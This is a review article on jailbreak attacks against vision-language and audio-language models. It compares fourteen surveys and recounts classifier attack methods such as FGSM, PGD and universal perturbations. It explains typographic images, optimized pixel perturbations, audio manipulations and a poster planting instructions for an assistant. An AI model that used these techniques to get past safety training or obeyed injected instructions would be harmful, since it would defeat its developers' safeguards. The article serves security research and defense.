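# Surveys of jailbreak attacks on multimodal and vision-language models

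## What is a jailbreak through an image or a sound?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give output that its developers trained it to refuse. The best-known jailbreaks are text, but many language models now accept other kinds of input, and since 2023 researchers have shown that pictures and recordings can also be jailbreaks. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. An audio-language model takes speech or other sound directly. Both are multimodal models, as are models that take video.

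### From a photograph to an answer

Most vision-language models use three components to answer a question about an image, such as "What is on sale here?" about a photograph of a street market. The vision encoder cuts the photograph into small squares (patches) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch shows. In the experiments in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 16 rows of 16 patches, or 256 vectors, and doubling the resolution yields 1,024. The connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then takes the image vectors and the question as a single sequence and produces the answer piece by piece.

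Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole process in one line:

p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer. E is the encoder, P the connector, f the language model and emb(q) the vectors for the words of the question; the semicolon joins the two sequences. The projected patches enter the language model "exactly as if they were token embeddings", where tokens are words and word fragments. A written prompt can only draw on a fixed vocabulary, but pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use an image to produce vectors that correspond to no word. Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, regard this continuous, high-dimensional input as a weak link for this reason.

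A small trained connector can be enough to let a text-only language model process images. Lee and colleagues connected GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion parameters, to an existing image encoder with about 400 million. They froze both and trained only a connector with 50 million parameters. On MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions about images, accuracy rose from 42.3% without the images to 56.8% with them. GLM-5.2 had learned whatever it knew about refusing requests from text, and its weights did not change when image input was added.

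Developers usually train more than the connector. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model-building team, started Qwen3-VL with a pretrained encoder and a connector that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one. The team trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on about a trillion. Kimi K3's developers instead trained its encoder from scratch alongside the language model. Gemma 4 12B Unified, which *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) uses as a template, has no separate encoder. A thin layer maps raw pixels straight into the language model.

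Models process sound in a similar way. Early systems transcribed speech and passed the transcript to a language model, which, as *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) notes, carried transcription errors forward and lost non-verbal cues. Newer models skip the transcript. In Qwen3.5-Omni (Qwen, 2026), software samples the recording 16,000 times a second and converts it into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands over time. An audio encoder then produces one vector for roughly every 160 milliseconds, so a ten-second question becomes about 62 vectors. These vectors can carry traces of accent, emotion and background noise. However, the system no longer produces a transcript that a developer could use to screen the request.

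### What safety training covers

After a language model's main training, developers train it to refuse harmful requests, using examples of such requests and suitable responses. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that harmful examples containing images are much harder to collect than harmful text. Multimodal models therefore tend to inherit their refusal behavior from the language model inside them and receive little safety training of their own.

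In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well the inheritance holds up by putting 972 harmful requests to six models, each request once in text alone and once through text and an image.

| Model | Refused, text only (%) | Refused, text and image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2 | 49.3 |
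| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 |

The illustrated version could be vaguer, making the harm harder to detect, but this can explain only a small part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compare the two versions, and these models classified 97% and 98% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent. When the four open models did not refuse, an average of 92% of their responses addressed the harmful request at least in part.

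There are two possible explanations for the rest. Ye and colleagues emphasize forgetting, meaning that training a language model to handle images can weaken the safety behavior it had before. Zhang and colleagues argue that the behavior survives but fails to activate. They found a direction in each open model's internal activity that separates harmful texts the model refused from harmless ones. When they shifted the activity for harmless image-and-text inputs along this direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of the inputs, compared with 0% to 18% for a shift of equal size at right angles to it. The models could evidently still refuse. In Qwen2.5-VL, however, 92% of harmful text inputs fell on the refusing side of the boundary, compared with 43% of the illustrated versions.

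D'Incà and colleagues found a somewhat different effect in Gemma 3, where harmless and harmful images both leaned toward refusal. This suggests that images blur the distinction between the two and do not always shift a model toward compliance. On either account, a model's refusals are less reliable when an image is present, even without a sophisticated attack.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as its attack success rate (ASR):

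ASR = unsafe answers ÷ harmful requests tried

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, give the formal version:

ASR = (1/n) · Σ E(x̃ᵢ, M(x̃ᵢ))

The attacker alters n harmful requests, where x̃ᵢ is the i-th altered request and M(x̃ᵢ) is the model's response to it. The judge E returns 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 otherwise. Feng and colleagues count a response as unsafe if it raises the risk of real harm to people's bodies, minds, relationships, money or information, or if it breaks the safety policy in some other way.

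The success rate depends heavily on the judge, which may be a person, a set of rules or another language model. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* that the meaning of the rate also varies with the task. Some papers count an attack as successful when the model outputs an exact phrase chosen by the attacker, and others when the meaning of its answer shifts. The rate also rises, with no change in the model, if an attacker may submit many variants of a request and needs only one to work.

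Models can give unsafe answers even without an attack, so zero is the wrong baseline for attack success. When Feng and colleagues used a synthetic voice to read 100 harmful requests aloud, with no attack added, ten open audio-language models gave unsafe answers 7.1% of the time on average. The same models refused 17.1% of harmless requests. This benign refusal rate is needed alongside the attack success rate, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

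### Perturbations and levels of access

Some of these attacks come directly from earlier work on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, often by a change that people do not notice. Researchers typically limit the change with a perturbation budget, written ε. If δ is the change to the image, a common form of the limit is

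‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no single pixel may move by more than ε. With a budget of 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel at 120 could end up anywhere from 118 to 122.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) treats the jailbreak as the same kind of problem as the classifier attack, with a different goal. Instead of looking for a change that produces a wrong label, the attacker looks for the change within the budget that maximizes the probability of forbidden content in the output.

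An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the responses. They may prepare the image on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target, and hope that the image transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. According to *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026), transfer often weakens between models with different architectures.

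Gray-box access lies between white-box and black-box access, but surveys define it differently. For Ye and colleagues, it means knowing the architecture without the weights or gradients. Liu and colleagues include anyone who has the gradients of the vision encoder or uses a surrogate model. Jain and colleagues also count knowledge of the encoder as gray-box, but treat transfer from a surrogate as a black-box method. In 2023, Dong and colleagues used publicly available encoders to prepare images that fooled Bard, then Google's chatbot. Liu and colleagues class this attack as gray-box, while Jain and colleagues class it as black-box. Of the 65 works Jain and colleagues tabulate, they count 36 as black-box, 16 as white-box, 4 as gray-box and 9 as mixed. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, some of the 36 would probably be gray-box, so such totals are a poor guide to how exposed commercial systems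 are.

### Three groups of attack

Suppose a museum runs a multimodal assistant for visitors and has trained it never to reveal the solution to the children's treasure hunt. A visitor could try to extract the solution in several ways.

In an **optimized perturbation** attack, the visitor uploads a photograph of a teapot, though the subject doesn't matter. The photograph looks ordinary, but a program has adjusted its pixels step by step to make the assistant more likely to give the solution.

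**Readable or meaningful images.** An attacker can write the forbidden question on a card, photograph it and send the photo with an innocent typed message. An attack that relies on readable words in an image is called a typographic attack. Pictures without words can also be used, for instance to show the object that the typed question avoids naming. Both kinds of attack work because the model interprets the image correctly, and neither requires the attacker to compute anything.

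In an audio jailbreak, an attacker speaks the request and changes the accent, tone of voice or speed, or mixes in specially computed noise. Feng and colleagues divide audio attacks into four layers: what the speaker says, how the speaker says it, engineered changes to the sound wave, and changes to the encoder's internal representations.

The audio group therefore includes both computed noise and plain speech. It is separate because the channel is different and because there is less research on it. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. *Jailbreak Connectivity* divides attacks differently, into instructions placed in images, adversarial perturbations and transfer attacks, but a perturbed image prepared on a surrogate model belongs in both of the last two categories.

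### Attacks that are not jailbreaks

Many surveys cover jailbreaks together with three other kinds of attack, which Jain and colleagues distinguish by the attacker's goal. An integrity attack makes the model give a wrong answer without making it break a rule. For example, the museum's assistant might describe the teapot as a violin. In an injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that the model will process. A poster in the gallery might tell any assistant to recommend the gift shop, and a visitor who photographs the poster becomes the victim. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker adds doctored examples so that, say, a small mark in a photograph later triggers behavior the attacker chose. Of the 65 works they cover, Jain and colleagues count 20 on integrity, 21 on safety and jailbreaks, 14 on injection and 11 on poisoning, with one work in two categories.

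These numbers make the boundaries look firmer than they are. Five of the eight papers that Liu and colleagues discuss under prompt injection also appear in their section on jailbreaks. Surveys also classify the Bard attack differently. Jain and colleagues treat it as an integrity attack because the chatbot gave wrong descriptions, while *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) places it under jailbreaks because the images also got past Bard's detectors for faces and toxic content. Both accounts of the attack are accurate. Differences in the number of jailbreaks that surveys list therefore partly reflect how each survey classifies attacks.

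Classification also bears on a larger disagreement about whether these jailbreaks are a new problem or an old one in a new setting. Jain and colleagues trace part of the weakness of multimodal models to their pretrained encoders, which can inherit flaws already found in image and audio classifiers. If this is the main cause, a decade of results on classifiers should indicate how the new attacks will behave and which defenses are likely to fail. The photographed card doesn't fit this account well, because nobody has perturbed it, the model reads it correctly, and an ordinary classifier has no refusals to circumvent. It therefore helps to check which view each survey takes.

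## Which surveys cover these attacks, and how do they choose and sort them?

Between October 2023 and August 2026, researchers published at least fourteen reviews that cover jailbreaks through images or sound, usually alongside other attacks. The reviews include different papers and group them differently. Both choices affect how common each kind of attack appears and how closely the attacks seem to resemble older ones.

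### The surveys in order of date

The earliest survey, *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Erfan Shayegani and colleagues, 2023), covers attacks on text-only models, multimodal models and larger systems built around them. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Text* (Xin Liu and colleagues, early 2024) is a short overview. *Unbridled Icarus* (Fan, Cao and colleagues, April 2024) covers only the risks of image inputs.

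Two surveys devoted to jailbreaks appeared in mid-2024. They were *From LLMs to MLLMs*, by Wang and colleagues, and *JailbreakZoo*, by Jin and colleagues, who revised it in November 2025. Both deal with text-only models as well as vision-language models. In July, Daizong Liu and colleagues published their survey of attacks on vision-language models, which includes attacks other than jailbreaks. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, by Chiyu Zhang and colleagues, came at the subject from the other side, as a history of attacks on computer vision that ends with vision-language models. The last survey of the year, by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, added models that produce pictures, video or sound. (Its first author is Xuannan Liu, the third Liu on the list.)

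Ye and colleagues surveyed attacks, defenses and evaluation together in February 2025. Other reviews from that year cover related topics, such as Yeo and Choi's on multimodal prompt injection. Jain and colleagues published their survey, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, in 2026. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, from the same year, is a general work that covers jailbreaks of every kind in one subsection. Feng and colleagues reviewed audio in May. The most recent of the fourteen surveys is *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, by Li, Zhao and colleagues, from August 2026.

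| Date | Survey | Scope | Inputs | Main sorting principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Shayegani and colleagues | Attacks on language models | Text, multimodal | Kind of system attacked |
| Early 2024 | Xin Liu and colleagues | Safety of multimodal models | Text, images | Evaluation, attack, defense |
| Apr 2024 | Fan and colleagues | Attacks and defenses | Mainly images | How the attacker prepares the input |
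| Mid-2024 | Wang and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Text, images | Benchmarks, attacks, defenses |
| 2024, revised Nov 2025 | *JailbreakZoo* | Jailbreaks and defenses | Text, images | Type of jailbreak |
| Jul 2024 | Daizong Liu and colleagues | Attacks of all kinds | Text, images | Type of attack |
| Late 2024 | Chiyu Zhang and colleagues | Adversarial attacks on vision | Mainly images | Historical development |
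| Nov 2024 | Xuannan Liu and colleagues | Jailbreaks and defenses | Text, images, video, audio | Stage of the model |
| Feb 2025 | Ye and colleagues | Attacks, defenses, evaluation | Text, images | Training or use, then attacker access |
| Jan 2026 | *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* | Jailbreaks, defenses, evaluation | Text, images | Attack technique |
| Mar 2026 | Jain and colleagues | Attacks of all kinds | Text, images, video, audio | Attacker's goal |
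| May 2026 | Feng and colleagues | Jailbreaks and defenses | Audio | Layer of the spoken input |
| Aug 2026 | Li and colleagues | Attacks and unprovoked errors | Mainly images | Where the combining of inputs fails |

The word "multimodal" in a survey's title doesn't reliably indicate which attacks it covers. Xuannan Liu and colleagues list 45 entries in their summary of attacks, but 20 of them use written prompts alone to make an image generator produce a forbidden picture, and only two are attacks through audio. Li and colleagues say that most of the literature concerns vision-language models, though they expect their concepts to apply to other inputs.

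### How papers get into a survey

In their introductions, Fan et al., Daizong Liu et al., Xuannan Liu et al. and Ye et al. describe their scope but give no search terms or rules for including or excluding papers. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing attack was too recent, judged unimportant or overlooked.

Jain and colleagues are much more explicit about how they chose papers. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for terms related to adversarial attacks and to language models that process text, vision, audio or video. They ran separate searches for audio attacks, which were scarcer. To qualify, a paper had to test an attack on a model that takes at least two kinds of input and has a language model at its core, even if the attack used only one kind, such as sound. The attack had to aim to cause wrong answers, unsafe answers, hijacked instructions or lasting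 damage through training. The paper also had to be in English and peer-reviewed.

The survey analyzes 88 works. It tabulates the results of 65 studies of attacks and weaknesses, and uses the other 23 works in its discussion of defenses. Of the 65 studies, 45 come from its main classification and 20 from its discussions of attacker access and underlying causes. Most of the 65 involve images or video, and only nine involve audio. Judging by citation dates, 34 are from 2025, 22 from 2024, 7 from 2023 and 2 from earlier. None is from 2026, although the survey came out in March of that year.

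The biggest omission is research on image classifiers. Attacks on classifiers, or on CLIP, a widely used vision encoder trained to match pictures with captions, qualify only if someone also tested them on a multimodal language model. Jain and colleagues cite older robustness research in their background and defense sections, but their rules keep it out of the tabulated 65, so its absence there doesn't show whether the older results apply. The rules also exclude text-only jailbreaks, technical reports that haven't been peer reviewed, and studies of failures that no attacker caused.

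Excluding preprints delays a survey's coverage, sometimes by more than a year. FigStep, a typographic attack, circulated as a preprint in 2023 but was not published at a conference until 2025. Fan and colleagues discussed it in April 2024. Ye and colleagues marked 13 of the 28 attacks they listed on finished models as preprints, including six of the seven black-box attacks, which need no inside knowledge of the model. In the list by Xuannan Liu and colleagues, 23 of 45 entries are preprints. A strict peer-review rule would have removed about half of each list at the time.

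Jain and colleagues apply their own rules inconsistently. Their nine audio works include a 2017 attack that sends inaudible commands to voice assistants and a 2018 attack on speech-to-text software. Both target speech recognition and predate multimodal language models. The list has only seven works without images or video. Removing these two and another two that target text alone leaves three. The field therefore appears to neglect audio even more than one would infer from the count of nine, at least in the papers this search found.

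Peer review is harder to check, because the reference list often cites the preprint of a paper that a conference later published. Jain and colleagues describe the 65 works as having "full empirical characterization", but the results vary in detail. Many entries give only the highest rate from the original paper, and a few give no number, only "High Success Rate", "Consistently high" or "Not provided". The results column also mixes attack success rates with drops in accuracy and measures of similarity, so averaging it would be meaningless.

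### How selection changes the picture

Four of the surveys label each attack in their summary tables by the access it requires. The totals below are counts of the table rows, except those from Jain and colleagues, who publish their own totals.

| Survey | Attacks listed | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 23 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Xuannan Liu and colleagues | 45 | 13 | 5 | 27 | 0 |
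| Ye and colleagues | 28 | 14 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Jain and colleagues | 65 | 16 | 4 | 36 | 9 |

Black-box attacks make up 60% of one list and 25% of the other in the second and third surveys in the table, which are three months apart, too little time for the field to have changed that much. Image generators account for some of the difference. Without them, Xuannan Liu and colleagues have 25 entries, 13 of them black-box. Ye and colleagues include many attacks that are not jailbreaks. By their own labels, eight of their 14 white-box attacks do not aim at forbidden output.

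The counts reflect what researchers chose to study and what the surveys included. They don't measure how often an attacker with a given level of access would succeed.

### Four ways to sort an attack

Ye and colleagues first separate attacks during training from attacks on a finished model. They divide the second group by what the attacker knows, and then by whether the attack works through one kind of input or several. This helps a company that keeps its model's weights secret see which attacks remain possible. But it also groups together attacks with very different consequences. The white-box group contains images that elicit forbidden text, images that make a model misidentify an object, and "verbose images", which waste computing power by making the model's answers longer.

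Xuannan Liu and colleagues sort attacks by where they act on a request's path through the model, which runs from the input to the encoder, the generator and the output. They sort defenses the same way, so a reader can find the defenses that operate at the same point as a given attack. The levels largely duplicate a grouping by the attacker's access. All 27 black-box entries are at the input or output level, all five gray-box entries are at the encoder level, and all 13 white-box entries are at the generator level, where "generator" means the entire model. The survey uses "transfer injection" to mean moving harmful content from text into an image or recording, not transfer from one model to another.

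Daizong Liu and colleagues sort attacks into four types: adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. The types are based on different criteria. "Adversarial attack" describes a method, "jailbreak" a result and "data poisoning" the point at which the attacker intervenes. An image with pixels optimized to elicit forbidden text is therefore both an adversarial attack and a jailbreak. The survey puts such cases in a subgroup of jailbreaks based on adversarial perturbations, but the overlap with prompt injection remains.

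Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal and treat access separately. They argue that grouping attacks by type of input splits up related ones, because the same construction can work through several types. Sorting by goal, however, separates attacks that rely on almost the same calculation, such as a perturbation that causes a wrong description and one that elicits forbidden instructions. That calculation also links both to attacks on classifiers.

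Two other schemes come closer to explaining how an attack works. Fan and colleagues sort attacks by how the attacker prepares the material, dividing them into structure-based, perturbation-based and poisoning attacks. In a "structure-based" attack, the attacker composes an image by hand or with an image generator. This group corresponds fairly well to the readable images described earlier, and the perturbation-based group to the optimized ones.

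Li and colleagues instead group problems by where the combination of inputs goes wrong. A fault may enter through one input and spread ("compromised modality integration"), the representations of image and text may stop matching ("modality misalignment"), or harmless parts may become harmful together ("fused safety risks"). These categories cover failures in general, so they also include errors that no attacker caused. Of the 30 studies in their summary of threats, seven concern hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false.

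Audio needs its own categories at a finer level. Besides their four layers of attack, Feng and colleagues describe three groups of defenses (separate guard models, training-free methods and methods that require training) and three groups of benchmarks, or standard tests. The first group of benchmarks compares audio with other inputs, the second tests features found only in sound, and the third involves an exchange over several turns.

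### One paper under six systems

One attack shows how much these choices matter. In *Jailbreak in Pieces* (2023), Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh altered an image so that a vision encoder represented it as something harmful, then paired it with a harmless-sounding question. They needed access to the encoder but not to the language model. Six surveys classify the attack as follows.

| Survey | Category given to *Jailbreak in Pieces* |
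|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Black-box, structure-based jailbreak |
| Daizong Liu and colleagues | Jailbreak by adversarial perturbation; also multimodal prompt injection |
| Xuannan Liu and colleagues | Gray-box, encoder-level, gradient-based jailbreak |
| Ye and colleagues | Gray-box, cross-modality attack on a finished model |
| Jain and colleagues | Integrity attack; elsewhere a gray-box safety attack; elsewhere black-box |
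| Li and colleagues | Compromised modality integration; also targeted modality misalignment |

Some of these differences are harmless. "Encoder-level" and "cross-modality" are both true of the attack and describe different aspects of it. But the entry from Fan and colleagues looks like a mistake. They say the attackers used image generators to make pictures with malicious content and put these directly into the input. According to Ye and colleagues, the attackers used such pictures as targets, optimizing another image until the encoder represented it in nearly the same way. The black-box label doesn't fit either, because Fan and colleagues' own definition of gray-box access includes knowledge of the encoder's gradients.

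Jain and colleagues say that each attack gets one main category based on its goal, which makes their three placements harder to reconcile. Integrity attacks need not break safety rules, but *Jailbreak in Pieces* was meant to, and Jain and colleagues say that the attack's images steer a model toward harmful responses. They seem to have placed it under integrity because of its mechanism, since it appears in that family's subgroup for manipulating internal representations. A scheme meant to sort attacks by goal therefore also sorts them by method at its second level.

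The access labels conflict as well. One of the survey's summaries labels the attack gray-box, which fits the survey's own definition, but the list of 65 works counts it among the 36 black-box works. Moving one paper would hardly change the totals, but this paper is well known and all these surveys cover it. The labels for less familiar papers probably contain similar inconsistencies. The list has 70 rows because five works appear twice, one of them as gray-box in one row and white-box in the other.

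Surveys even define "targeted" differently. Ye and colleagues label *Jailbreak in Pieces* untargeted because they reserve "targeted" for attacks that force a particular output chosen in advance. Li and colleagues call it targeted because the altered image imitates a particular harmful representation inside the model. The attackers choose that representation but not the exact words of the answer, so each label is correct under its own definition.

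All four surveys in the access table call FigStep black-box, since the attacker only needs to send an image and read the reply. They do disagree about its category. The confusion over access is mostly about attacks like *Jailbreak in Pieces*, where part of the target is public and the rest is secret. Many vision-language models are built this way, with a published encoder attached to another company's language model.

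### Claims to be first

Researchers usually justify a new survey by pointing to a gap. Daizong Liu and colleagues claim to give the first comprehensive overview of attacks on vision-language models, covering attacks on one kind of input and on several. The claim to be first depends on the word "comprehensive", because their own comparison lists earlier surveys by Xin Liu and by Fan, and calls Xin Liu's the first on the safety of these models. The comparison leaves out the 2023 survey by Shayegani and colleagues, which already had a part on multimodal attacks. They also count *From LLMs to MLLMs* among the 41 works in their four categories, under "other methods" of jailbreak attack, although it is a survey and proposes no attack.

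In November 2024, Xuannan Liu and colleagues claimed the "first unified framework" for jailbreaks across different inputs, outputs and types of model. This claim is narrower and holds up better. The earlier reviews they cite cover either models that produce text or models that produce images, and none of the earlier surveys in the table above covers both. Surveys of jailbreaks through images already existed, but theirs was the first to combine the two literatures.

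The 2026 surveys use the word "first" more carefully but still overstate what is new. According to its abstract, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* differs from prior work by covering the whole range from text-only to multimodal models. *From LLMs to MLLMs* and *JailbreakZoo* both covered that range in 2024.

Jain and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's objective into four families: integrity attacks, jailbreaks, control and injection, and poisoning. They present this as a complement to existing surveys, which they say mostly sort by kind of input, point of attack or application. But the families match the four types that Daizong Liu and colleagues had used 20 months earlier, based partly on attackers' "motivations", and Fan and colleagues had also labeled every attack with one or more of six objectives. The second half of Jain's analysis is more original, because it connects each family to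 the model weaknesses that make it possible.

Li and colleagues object that earlier surveys "largely adopt uni-modal taxonomies", or categories designed for models with one kind of input. They compare their survey with seven others and credit only their own with a taxonomy based on how multimodal models work. The seven don't include Xuannan Liu's survey, which has an encoder level, or Jain's. Jain's survey, which appeared five months before Li's, has a section on weaknesses in how models align and combine their inputs. Li and colleagues use these weaknesses as their categories, whereas Jain and colleagues use them to explain theirs.

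## What was known about adversarial examples before vision-language models?

When the first survey of multimodal attacks appeared in October 2023, researchers had been fooling image classifiers for a decade. They could generate adversarial examples with little computation, and they knew that many of these examples fool more than one model. They had also broken at least twenty published defenses, but they had not settled why adversarial examples exist.

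### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier give it a label of their choice. They wrote the task as

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

where x is the image, r the change, f the classifier and l the chosen label. ‖r‖₂ measures the overall size of the change, and the last condition keeps all m pixel values within the valid range of brightness. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so they used a standard optimization method to find approximate solutions.

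"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tested small networks that read handwritten digits, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. For every image tested, the paper found a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet labeled every altered picture an ostrich.

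These changes lower accuracy far more than random noise does. On the digits, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet accuracy was still 51%. A classifier that is accurate on noisy images may therefore have no protection against an attacker.

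Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" so improbable that ordinary test images never fall in them, but so numerous that almost every image is near one. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which occur everywhere on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational.

### The linearity argument

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simpler cause in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas many people had assumed the cause was their extreme non-linearity.

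Their argument starts with a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If w is the list of weights and η the change to the image, then

wᵀ(x + η) = wᵀx + wᵀη

so the change moves the score by wᵀη. An attacker who may move each input value by at most ε gets the largest increase by raising every value with a positive weight by ε and lowering every value with a negative weight by ε. With n input values and an average weight size of m, the score rises by εmn. The limit on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

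A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, three for each pixel. Suppose that the average weight size is 0.01 and that ε is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. If every change is aligned with its weight, the score shifts by

150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 47

If the attacker instead chooses each sign by tossing a coin, most of the changes cancel out. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, so, for weights of equal size, the score typically shifts by only

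√150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.12

Both changes move each input value by the same amount, and the two altered images would look about equally close to the original, but the aligned change is nearly 400 times as effective. This explains the contrast with random noise that Szegedy and colleagues observed. It also suggests that an attacker can have a larger effect with high-resolution images, provided that the weights don't shrink as the number of inputs grows.

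Deep networks are not linear models, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers build them largely from components that behave in nearly linear ways, because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attacker should be able to treat the network as linear near a given image and calculate the whole change in one go. This is the fast gradient sign method:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

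J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. θ is the network's weights, and y is the correct label. The method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient ∇ₓJ and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

With a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, this single step made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The change is visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, a smaller budget of 0.1 led to an error rate of 87.15%. Those images had been rescaled first, so this budget isn't directly comparable with 8/255.

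Because the method takes so little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could also generate new adversarial examples throughout training and teach the network to classify them correctly. This technique, called adversarial training, reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as expected from the calculation above, since random noise rarely changes a score much.

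### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

A single step works well only if the gradient stays roughly the same all the way to the edge of the budget, which is evidently not the case on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey of the classifier literature, reports that error rates for the fast gradient sign method stayed between about 63% and 69% across a sixteenfold range of budgets, from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale.

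An attacker can do better by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Each step follows the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps, and L is the loss for the network with weights θ when the correct label is y. The attack computes the gradient at the current image xₜ, not at the original, so the direction can change between steps. The step size α sets how far each pixel value moves in one step. If a value moves more than ε from its original, the projection Π resets it to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a pixel starts at 120 and the budget ε is 8, the projection resets any value above 128 to 128. The attack usually starts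 from a random point within the budget.

This search can get stuck at a poor solution. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They based this on experiments rather than a proof, and acknowledged that the search could have missed rare images with much higher loss.

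They described attack and defense as two halves of one problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that produces the highest loss. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average (E) over the training images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and trains the network on the altered images.

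Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the protection lowered ordinary accuracy by about eight points. Handwritten digits were much easier, with 98.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

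Networks trained only against the fast gradient sign method with a large budget withstood that attack but had no resistance to PGD, so a defense against a weak attack can look better than it is. Robustness also required larger networks. Small ones trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

### Transfer and universal perturbations

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples can transfer between networks, though this required larger changes than attacking a known model. They split 60,000 images of digits in half, trained networks on each half, and tested adversarial examples made for one network on the others. When the changes were just large enough to fool the first network, a network trained on the other half misclassified only 5.9% of the images. After the researchers enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, it misclassified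 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

How well an attack transfers also depends on how the surrogate was trained. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images, with images prepared on two other networks. Images from a separately trained copy that had also gone through adversarial training reduced the target's accuracy to 64.2%. Images from a network with the same architecture but ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%. Attacking the target directly with the same number of steps reduced it to 50.0%.

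All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single perturbation can work for most images. Their algorithm goes through a set of 10,000 training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, it adds the smallest further perturbation that would do so, then scales or clips the total to keep it within the budget. It repeats this until the perturbation changes the labels of a large enough share of the set.

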